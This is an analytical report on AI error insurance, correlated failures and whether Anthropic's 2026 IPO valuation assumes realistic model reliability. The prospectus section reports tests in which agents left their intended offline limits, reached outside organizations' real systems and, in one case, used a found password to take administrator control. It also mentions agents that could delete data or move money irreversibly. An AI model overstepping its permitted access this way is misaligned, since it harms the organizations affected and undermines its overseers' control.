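More accurate prices also did little to keep the simulated insurer solvent, which required a charge for bad years. Premiums covered claims and costs 23.8% of the time with a moderate charge and 79.8% of the time with a charge about three times as high, but fewer customers bought the policy at the higher charge.

The method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because an insurer needs comparable histories. It seems most useful for telling low-risk customers from high-risk ones, which would reduce adverse selection. Insurers would still have to use actual claims to set the overall level of premiums.

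### Insuring an AI's legal advice

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) proposes replacing human review with insurance for people who can't afford a lawyer. Many AI legal services come from start-ups that disclaim liability and have little money to pay damages. An insurer would set a maximum error rate for each type of legal task, monitor the service and raise its premium if it performed badly. A user harmed by an error could claim directly from the insurer without having to sue.

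In the paper's example, an AI error gets a $5,000 small claim dismissed. The user receives the full $5,000, with the start-up paying a $1,000 deductible and the insurer paying the other $4,000. If such errors happened in 1% of cases, the insurer would expect to pay $40 per case and would charge about $67 at a loss ratio of 60%. The start-up would also expect to pay $10 per case in deductibles, bringing the cost of protection to about $77. Adding an assumed $10 for the AI advice makes the total about $87, compared with an assumed $500 for a lawyer.

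Paying the full amount, however, can overcompensate the user. A user with only a 40% chance of winning had a case worth $2,000 before the error but would receive $5,000 after it. To pay a fair amount, the insurer would have to judge how strong the case was, which brings back some of the legal dispute that the proposal is meant to avoid. Amir and colleagues suggest starting with simple errors such as missed deadlines, which are easier to prove, but the lost case would still be just as hard to value.

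### When many firms claim at once

The premiums so far rest on the assumption that customers' losses are unrelated. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance a year of a $1 million claim, pays $20 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) × $1 million, or about $4.4 million. At a target loss ratio of 60%, the insurer collects $33.3 million in premiums, and claims exceed that in fewer than one year in 300.

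If there is also a 1% chance each year that a fault in a widely used model makes half the customers claim, the average rises only to $24.8 million (0.99 × $20 million + 0.01 × $500 million), but the standard deviation rises to about $48 million.

| | Independent claims | With a 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $20 million | $24.8 million |
| Standard deviation | $4.4 million | $48 million |
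| Premiums at a 60% loss ratio | $33.3 million | $41.3 million |
| Claims in a shared-fault year | – | $500 million |

The higher premiums don't solve the problem, because the insurer would need 12 years to collect $500 million from them. To be sure it can pay, it needs about $459 million of additional capital. If investors want a 10% annual return for risking that money, the insurer's annual costs rise by $46 million. Each customer's premium would then be about $87,000 instead of $33,300, although the customer's expected claim has risen by less than $5,000.

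Selling more policies doesn't help either. With 10,000 customers, independent claims would become more predictable relative to their average, but the shared fault would cost $5 billion.

Nobody knows whether 1% is a realistic figure. Trout and colleagues consider the danger low or manageable for now, partly because providers run several different models and many developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops responding, but helps much less when the model keeps giving wrong answers, because a firm won't switch until somebody notices. One court ruling that expands liability could also create a shared loss by exposing thousands of firms that use different models.

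### Limits, pools and public backstops

Insurers currently protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. An insurer could, for instance, pay no more than $100 million in total for claims caused by a single fault at one AI provider. If 500 customers claimed $1 million each, they would receive only $200,000 each. The cap would protect the insurer but leave 80% of each claim unpaid. The insurer and its customers could also disagree about what counts as a single fault. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

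Firms can reduce the shared risk themselves by using more than one provider. Leung and colleagues, who compare six remedies, expect this one to spread early because it needs no new institution. But firms have to pay to test and maintain a second system.

Insurers can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or firms can form a pool that pays its members' claims. Both arrangements spread losses only if the risks they cover differ. If every member of a pool uses the same model, they will all need money at once when it fails. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies, modeled on one that American nuclear operators share. Its members would have a reason to inspect one another, but only a few companies would share each loss, and competitors may not want to reveal their weaknesses.

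Catastrophe bonds bring in outside investors, who lose their money if a defined event happens. Leung and colleagues point out that nobody has found a good way to define that event for AI. A bond that paid out after a 24-hour outage would pay nothing for a model that stayed online but gave false answers for a month.

The government can act as the insurer of last resort. For American nuclear accidents, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, with the government as a backstop. A similar backstop for AI could keep insurers from leaving the market after a disaster. The objection is that taxpayers would take on losses that AI companies and their customers should pay for, which gives those companies less reason to prevent them. Trout and colleagues reserve it mainly for catastrophes above about $50 billion. A year in which an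 insurer loses $500 million is far below that threshold, and reinsurers could cover the loss if they hadn't taken on the same risk from other insurers.

### Whether insurance makes AI safer

Insurance can make a firm less careful. In the earlier example, when the error rate was 2%, each $4 check prevented an average of $5.40 in losses. If an insurer paid 80% of every loss, each check would save the firm only $1.08, less than it costs, so the firm would stop checking. Total losses would rise from $60,000 to $600,000 a year, and the insurer would pay most of them.

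The insurer can prevent this by requiring the checks or by charging much more if the firm skips them. Either way, the insurer has to know whether the firm's reviewers catch errors, which it can't learn from an annual questionnaire. It could find out from tests with planted errors or regular samples of reviewed work, if the firm agreed to share the results. Deductibles also help, because they leave the firm with some of the loss.

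Malpractice insurance offers a somewhat encouraging precedent. Trout and colleagues describe a project in which American insurers and anesthesiologists studied past claims to find safer practices. Insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted them. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

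The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. In a German survey, insured firms' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. That could mean insurers made their customers safer, but insurers also reject careless applicants, and careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurers reduce harm. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits, which stops other firms from learning from those customers' mistakes.

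An insurer that tests AI systems, sees the results of checks and adjusts its prices quickly could well reduce errors. An insurer that relies only on an application form mostly transfers the loss from the customer to itself. Neither insurer has a financial reason to prevent harm that its customers never have to pay for, such as when a chatbot wrongly denies refunds to people who don't complain.

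## Judging whether valuations assume realistic reliability

A firm that spends money on checking, insurance and compensation for AI errors has less to spend on the AI itself. An AI company's revenue and share price therefore depend partly on how reliable its models are. Investors rarely name an error rate when they buy shares, but they can estimate roughly how reliable the models would have to be to justify the price.

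### The most a customer will pay

For a single task, a customer should pay no more than

**Price ceiling = labor saved − cost of checking − expected loss**

Suppose the AI saves $50 of labor on a task, a person checks the result for $10, and the errors that person misses cost an average of $5 per task. The AI is then worth at most $35 per task to the customer. If checking became unnecessary and the average loss from errors stayed at $5, that maximum would rise 29%, to $45.

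Without a reviewer, the loss stays at $5 a task only if the model makes far fewer errors. The $5 could come from an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors, and an average cost of $2,500 for each one the reviewer misses. A customer who removed the reviewer and kept the same model would lose $50 a task, and the ceiling would be zero. To keep the loss at $5, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2%.

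| Error rate | Ceiling with a $10 check | Ceiling without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $35.00 | $0 |
| 1% | $37.50 | $25.00 |
| About 0.44% | About $39 | About $39 |
| 0.2% | $39.50 | $45.00 |
| 0.1% | $39.75 | $47.50 |

Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% adds only $2.50 to the ceiling, because the customer still needs the reviewer. Most of the gain comes after the rate falls below 0.44%, the break-even rate for checking in this example. An investor who expects each improvement in accuracy to raise prices by a similar amount will therefore overestimate the early increases and perhaps underestimate the later ones.

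Competition can also push the price below the ceiling. If a competitor sells an equally good model for $2 a task, the customer will pay about $2. Reliability then matters mainly because it increases the number of tasks worth giving to an AI. For example, a task that saves only $12 of labor has a ceiling of minus $3 with the same check and the same loss, so nobody would pay for an AI to do it. If the model is reliable enough that the customer can skip the check, the ceiling rises to $7.

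### Working backwards from $1.75 trillion

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If investors will pay 25 times the yearly profit of a mature Anthropic, and it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, that valuation implies a yearly profit of $70 billion on revenue of about $233 billion.

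Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, so the company would need about 3.4 times as much. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Profit needed | Revenue needed | Multiple of $68 billion |
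|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (25 times profit, 30% margin) | $70 billion | $233 billion | 3.4 |
| 15 times profit | $117 billion | $389 billion | 5.7 |
| 40 times profit | $44 billion | $146 billion | 2.1 |
| 20% margin | $70 billion | $350 billion | 5.1 |
| 40% margin | $70 billion | $175 billion | 2.6 |
| Investors wait five years and want 10% a year | $113 billion | $376 billion | 5.5 |

The first row understates the revenue Anthropic needs because it assumes the company already earns its mature profit. Investors who have to wait five years for that profit and want a 10% annual return need the company to be worth about $2.8 trillion by then, which is the value used in the last row. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the share price about 45% above the offer price on December 4. At that price, the company is worth nearly $2.2 trillion, and the revenue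 in the first row rises to about $289 billion.

None of these figures is unreasonable compared with the company's own projections. Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace annualized revenue would pass $233 billion in less than a year. But growth has already slowed from 144% in the previous quarter.

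Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, valued the company at $1.48 trillion before the offering. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his work, says he assumed revenue of nearly $1 trillion by 2036 and an operating margin a little below 30%. That revenue is over four times the $233 billion, mostly because he assumes investors will wait longer. If they want a return of 10% a year over ten years, and the shares then sell for 15 times profit, as they might once growth slows, the $1.75 trillion price also requires about $1 trillion of revenue. His worst case for 2036 was revenue of $200 billion, roughly what Anthropic hopes to earn in 2028.

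Ludovic Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, thinks such exercises are of little use for a business this young. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics. The table supports him, since reasonable inputs give answers from $146 billion to $389 billion. Working backwards from a valuation at least doesn't require a forecast. It gives the revenue that the valuation implies, and one can then ask what customers would have to do with the AI to produce that revenue.

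Bankers used a simpler method and compared Anthropic with other listed companies. The version of the Reuters report carried by Euronext puts Palantir's value at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and Cloudflare's and SpaceX's at 41.6 times. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third's, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion, and $1.75 trillion would be 35 times that. Anthropic looks cheap by this standard, but the comparison depends on the other three prices being right and leaves out reliability.

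### Which uses would have to run without human review

If customers pay Anthropic a quarter of the price ceiling, they pay $8.75 for the $50 task with a $35 ceiling. Revenue of $233 billion would then take about 27 billion such tasks a year, replacing $1.3 trillion of labor, roughly a tenth of all American wages and salaries. If each check takes ten minutes, reviewing every task would take about 2.5 million full-time reviewers. That is a lot for one company's customers, but it isn't impossible, so the valuation doesn't strictly require unchecked AI. If nobody had to check the work and the ceiling were $45, the same revenue would require replacing about $1 trillion of labor.

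Some uses, though, save too little to pay for a reviewer. Answering a support chat might cost a retailer $4 in wages. If an employee reviews each AI answer for $3, and the remaining errors cost 4 cents per answer, the retailer can pay at most 96 cents for the AI before it loses money. That is less than the 99 cents Intercom charged for a resolved conversation when it launched its agent. If nobody reviews the answers, and 2% of them are wrong at a cost of $20 each, the retailer can pay up to $3.60. So support bots make commercial sense only without review, and most already run that way. The same is true of sorting invoices, updating customer records and other office work in which checking the result takes nearly as long as producing it.

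Agents that work for days are a harder case, because they save a lot of labor but a person can't easily follow what they did. Either the reviewer examines only the finished work, or the agent has to be reliable enough to need no reviewer. Legal filings and financial advice are at the other extreme, because a professional remains responsible for the result and an hour of checking may be cheap compared with the fee. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's product for financial advisers requires human approval for investment recommendations and client communications. Customers for that product will keep paying for the $10 check even if the model improves.

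Programming, which brings in most of Anthropic's revenue today, is unusual because software does much of the checking. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) gives figures from the prospectus that show how much difference this may make. Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code, the programming tool, spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. Annual revenue of $233 billion would take about 13 million users at the higher rate or at least 259 million at the lower one.

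Programmers may also spend more because agents use a lot of computing power, or because Anthropic's models are best at code. But if the ease of checking code is an important reason, the spending won't spread to law or medicine just because the models become equally capable there. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) expects Anthropic to succeed in legal research, financial research and healthcare as it has with Claude Code, but those fields have no compiler to reject false statements.

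### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. The passages about agents and liability are more informative about the cost of ordinary errors than the warning that AI could threaten humanity, which most news coverage focused on.

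A draft that Reuters had already seen in September warned that errors by Anthropic's agents could do more harm because the agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run by themselves for days (Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026)). An agent could delete data or move money in ways that are difficult to reverse. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic added that the liability caps in its contracts might not prove "enforceable or adequate" against claims over such errors.

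That admission matters because the caps leave most of the loss with deployers. If a court refused to enforce a $120,000 cap on a $2 million loss, the provider could owe nearly 17 times as much as it planned for. Ordinary claims of this kind would still hardly affect the valuation. Anthropic has about 1,900 business customers that spend more than $1 million a year. If one in 100 of them won $50 million from it every year, the claims would total $950 million, or 1.4% of the $70 billion in profit that the share price implies. A fault that harmed hundreds of large customers at once would affect the valuation much more. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophic incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

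The filing also describes the law as unsettled. Customers or injured people could sue over product liability, negligence or a failure to warn, and courts haven't decided whether an AI system is a product or a service. It's also unclear when an agent's action legally binds the firm that deployed it. If an agent's orders didn't bind the firm, sellers would want a person to confirm each purchase, which would bring back some of the cost of human checking.

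Anthropic tells investors that autonomous work could move faster than human reviewers can monitor (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). It concedes that its safeguards are "incomplete" and may not work as intended (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also describes cybersecurity tests in which agents acted outside their limits. The tests were supposed to run offline, but someone had left the internet connected, and four models reached other organizations' real systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password and took administrator control. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight, so the main failure was in the setup. Still, the length of the sessions suggests that an agent can do a lot before a person steps in.

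The risk factors in a company's filing are a poor guide to probabilities. Lawyers list everything that might go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned, and a remote danger can take up as much space as a likely loss. Omissions may be more revealing. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, found that Anthropic's IPO filing mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Overreliance and lost skills would both reduce the share of errors that customers catch, and so lower the price ceiling.

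### Companies that sell legal, coding and support tools

Vendors that build on other companies' models have often sold shares at higher prices relative to their revenue. The table below uses figures that Harvey, Cursor and Sierra announced in the second half of 2025. These figures are about a year old, so they show what investors were willing to assume then and may not match what the companies are worth today. The last column again assumes a valuation of 25 times profit and a 30% margin.

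| Company | Sells | Value | Yearly revenue rate | Revenue the value implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Legal work | $8 billion | More than $100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cursor | Coding | $29.3 billion | More than $1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Sierra | Customer service | $10 billion | About $100 million | $1.3 billion |

Cursor had to grow about fourfold to justify its valuation, roughly as much as Anthropic does now, while Harvey and Sierra had to grow more than tenfold. Young companies with small revenues often grow that fast, so the larger multiples aren't necessarily less realistic.

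Harvey, Sierra and Cursor depend on reliability in different ways. Lawyers have to check Harvey's work whatever its error rate, so Harvey can grow with a model that still makes mistakes. But the cost of a lawyer's time will limit its prices. Reviewing every conversation would cost most of Sierra's customers too much, so Sierra needs a low error rate or tight limits on what its agents may do. Cursor benefits from automatic tests, though these don't catch every misunderstanding.

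An investor who owns shares in both a model provider and a vendor should also avoid counting the same savings twice. If a law firm's ceiling for a task is $35, the firm, Harvey and the model provider have to share that amount, so a forecast in which Harvey and the provider each keep $20 can't come true. Khan expects Anthropic to sell its own legal research tools, which would increase the conflict because Anthropic would then compete with Harvey, its customer, for Harvey's part of the $35.

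### Whether the models are improving fast enough

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on how often agents finish real work. When its researchers gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them in October 2026, up from 23% in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). These researchers know how to use the tools, so an ordinary company would probably see lower rates.

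An agent that succeeds only 46% of the time can be worth a lot if people recognize its failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour, and checking the agent's attempt costs $50. At a success rate of 23%, the agent saves $69 of labor on average, so after the check a customer could pay at most $19 per attempt and still break even. Doubling the success rate to 46% more than quadruples that limit, to $88. But if reviewers accepted one in ten of the failures, and each of those cost $2,500, the average loss of $135 a task would exceed the $88.

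The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For a task of the same size and checking cost, the ceilings would be $187 and $25. A valuation based on the average success rate would be wrong if most of the money is in writing serving code, which may well be the case because companies pay more for difficult work.

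Court records are weaker evidence that AI is reliable. The number of new decisions about AI fabrications appears to have fallen during 2026, but the remaining errors may still be too common for a firm to stop checking.

Customers' spending is stronger evidence that the models are useful, because few firms would greatly increase their spending on a tool whose errors cost them more than it saved. Anthropic reports that its qualified business customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, as Armstrong notes, while the median for listed software companies is 1.1 times. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's definition excludes individual subscribers.

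However, customers may not yet know how often the models err in their work. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released within the previous six months, which left customers little time to measure errors. Some errors, such as security holes, take longer than that to cause a loss. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported cost savings from AI below 10%. High checking costs could explain this, but so could slow adoption or using AI for work that was never expensive.

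### Uses that tolerate errors

Optimists can reply that AI companies don't need near-perfect models. A marketing team that asks for 20 slogans can throw out 15 bad ones and still use the other five. A scientist can test a suggested compound, and a programmer can run the code. People can easily discard the failures and keep the successes, so the number of good results matters more than the error rate. Anthropic's growth so far has come largely from this kind of work, and there is surely much more of it to do.

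Chakravorti argues that the benefits of AI look too large when people leave out the cost of checking its work. He also points out that some of the gains may depend on poor oversight. If a firm saves $10 a task by skipping a check and its customers bear the extra errors, the savings last only until a court, a regulator or an angry public makes the firm pay for those errors. An AI company whose revenue depends on those savings would then lose some of that revenue, even though its model had not gotten worse.

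The extra amount a customer will pay for a more accurate model is at most the difference in error rates multiplied by the cost of an error. If one model errs in 2% of tasks and a cheaper one in 4%, and a bad marketing draft costs $10, the better model is worth at most 20 cents more per draft. If the same models move money without supervision and an error costs $2,500, the limit rises to $50 per task. Where errors cost little, a cheap model is therefore a good substitute for an expensive one, which limits what vendors can charge for accuracy.

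Khan thinks businesses will keep paying extra for the best models, as they have for the best software over the past two decades. They may do so for abilities that cheaper models lack altogether. But Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, says Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models. If customers tolerate errors, the AI industry can become large without any one company in it earning high margins.

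### Competition, computing costs and debt

A fall in an AI company's revenue or share price doesn't show that its models are unreliable. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Anthropic may have lowered its prices because competitors cut theirs, and ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warns that a coming price war may limit its revenue further. Customers can benefit from more reliable models while the companies that make them earn less.

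OpenAI's revenue is just as hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, while OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two flat months might reflect disappointed customers, lower prices or stronger competitors, and the total doesn't show which.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because it had to rent computing power at short notice. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimates the company's margin at 44% and says it has to reach 70% to justify a $2 trillion valuation (Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*). His figures are higher than the operating margin, presumably because they leave out research and overheads. Cheaper chips or longer contracts could close much of the gap between 44%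 and 70% without any change in the error rate.

The same contracts make a reliability shortfall more damaging, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, while its customers can cut their usage quickly. Suppose the $233 billion of revenue assumes that customers have stopped checking, and that prices move in proportion to the ceiling. If customers still need the $10 check, the ceiling is $35 instead of $45 and revenue is $181 billion. A company that could cut its costs to match would keep its 30% margin and be worth about $1.36 trillion. If its costs stayed at $163 billion, its profit would fall to $18 billion and its value to about $450 billion, so a 22% shortfall in revenue would reduce its value by almost three-quarters.

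That is a severe case. The company could renegotiate some contracts and sell unused capacity, and prices are often too far below the ceiling to follow it closely. But it explains why the Bank of England's concern about debt is relevant to reliability. In late November the Bank warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. A borrower with fixed payments has less time to wait for models to improve, though the Bank wasn't judging how often they err.

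Markets can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI's reliability. On the Thursday after the American elections of November 3, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index dropped by nearly 6%. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, calls the election results a catalyst and argues that investors should stop treating all AI companies alike. A chipmaker gets paid when a data center buys its chips, even if the models that run there turn out to need constant supervision, but a company that sells the models' work has to persuade customers that they can afford the supervision.

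Investors could separate reliability from these other influences more easily if AI companies reported how much of their revenue comes from work that no person checks, and how much of that work is verified by software instead. Growth in unchecked legal or financial work, with steady prices and few claims, would be good evidence that customers found the models reliable enough. If the growth came from code that passes automatic tests, it would be much weaker evidence of reliability in the other fields where these companies hope to earn money.
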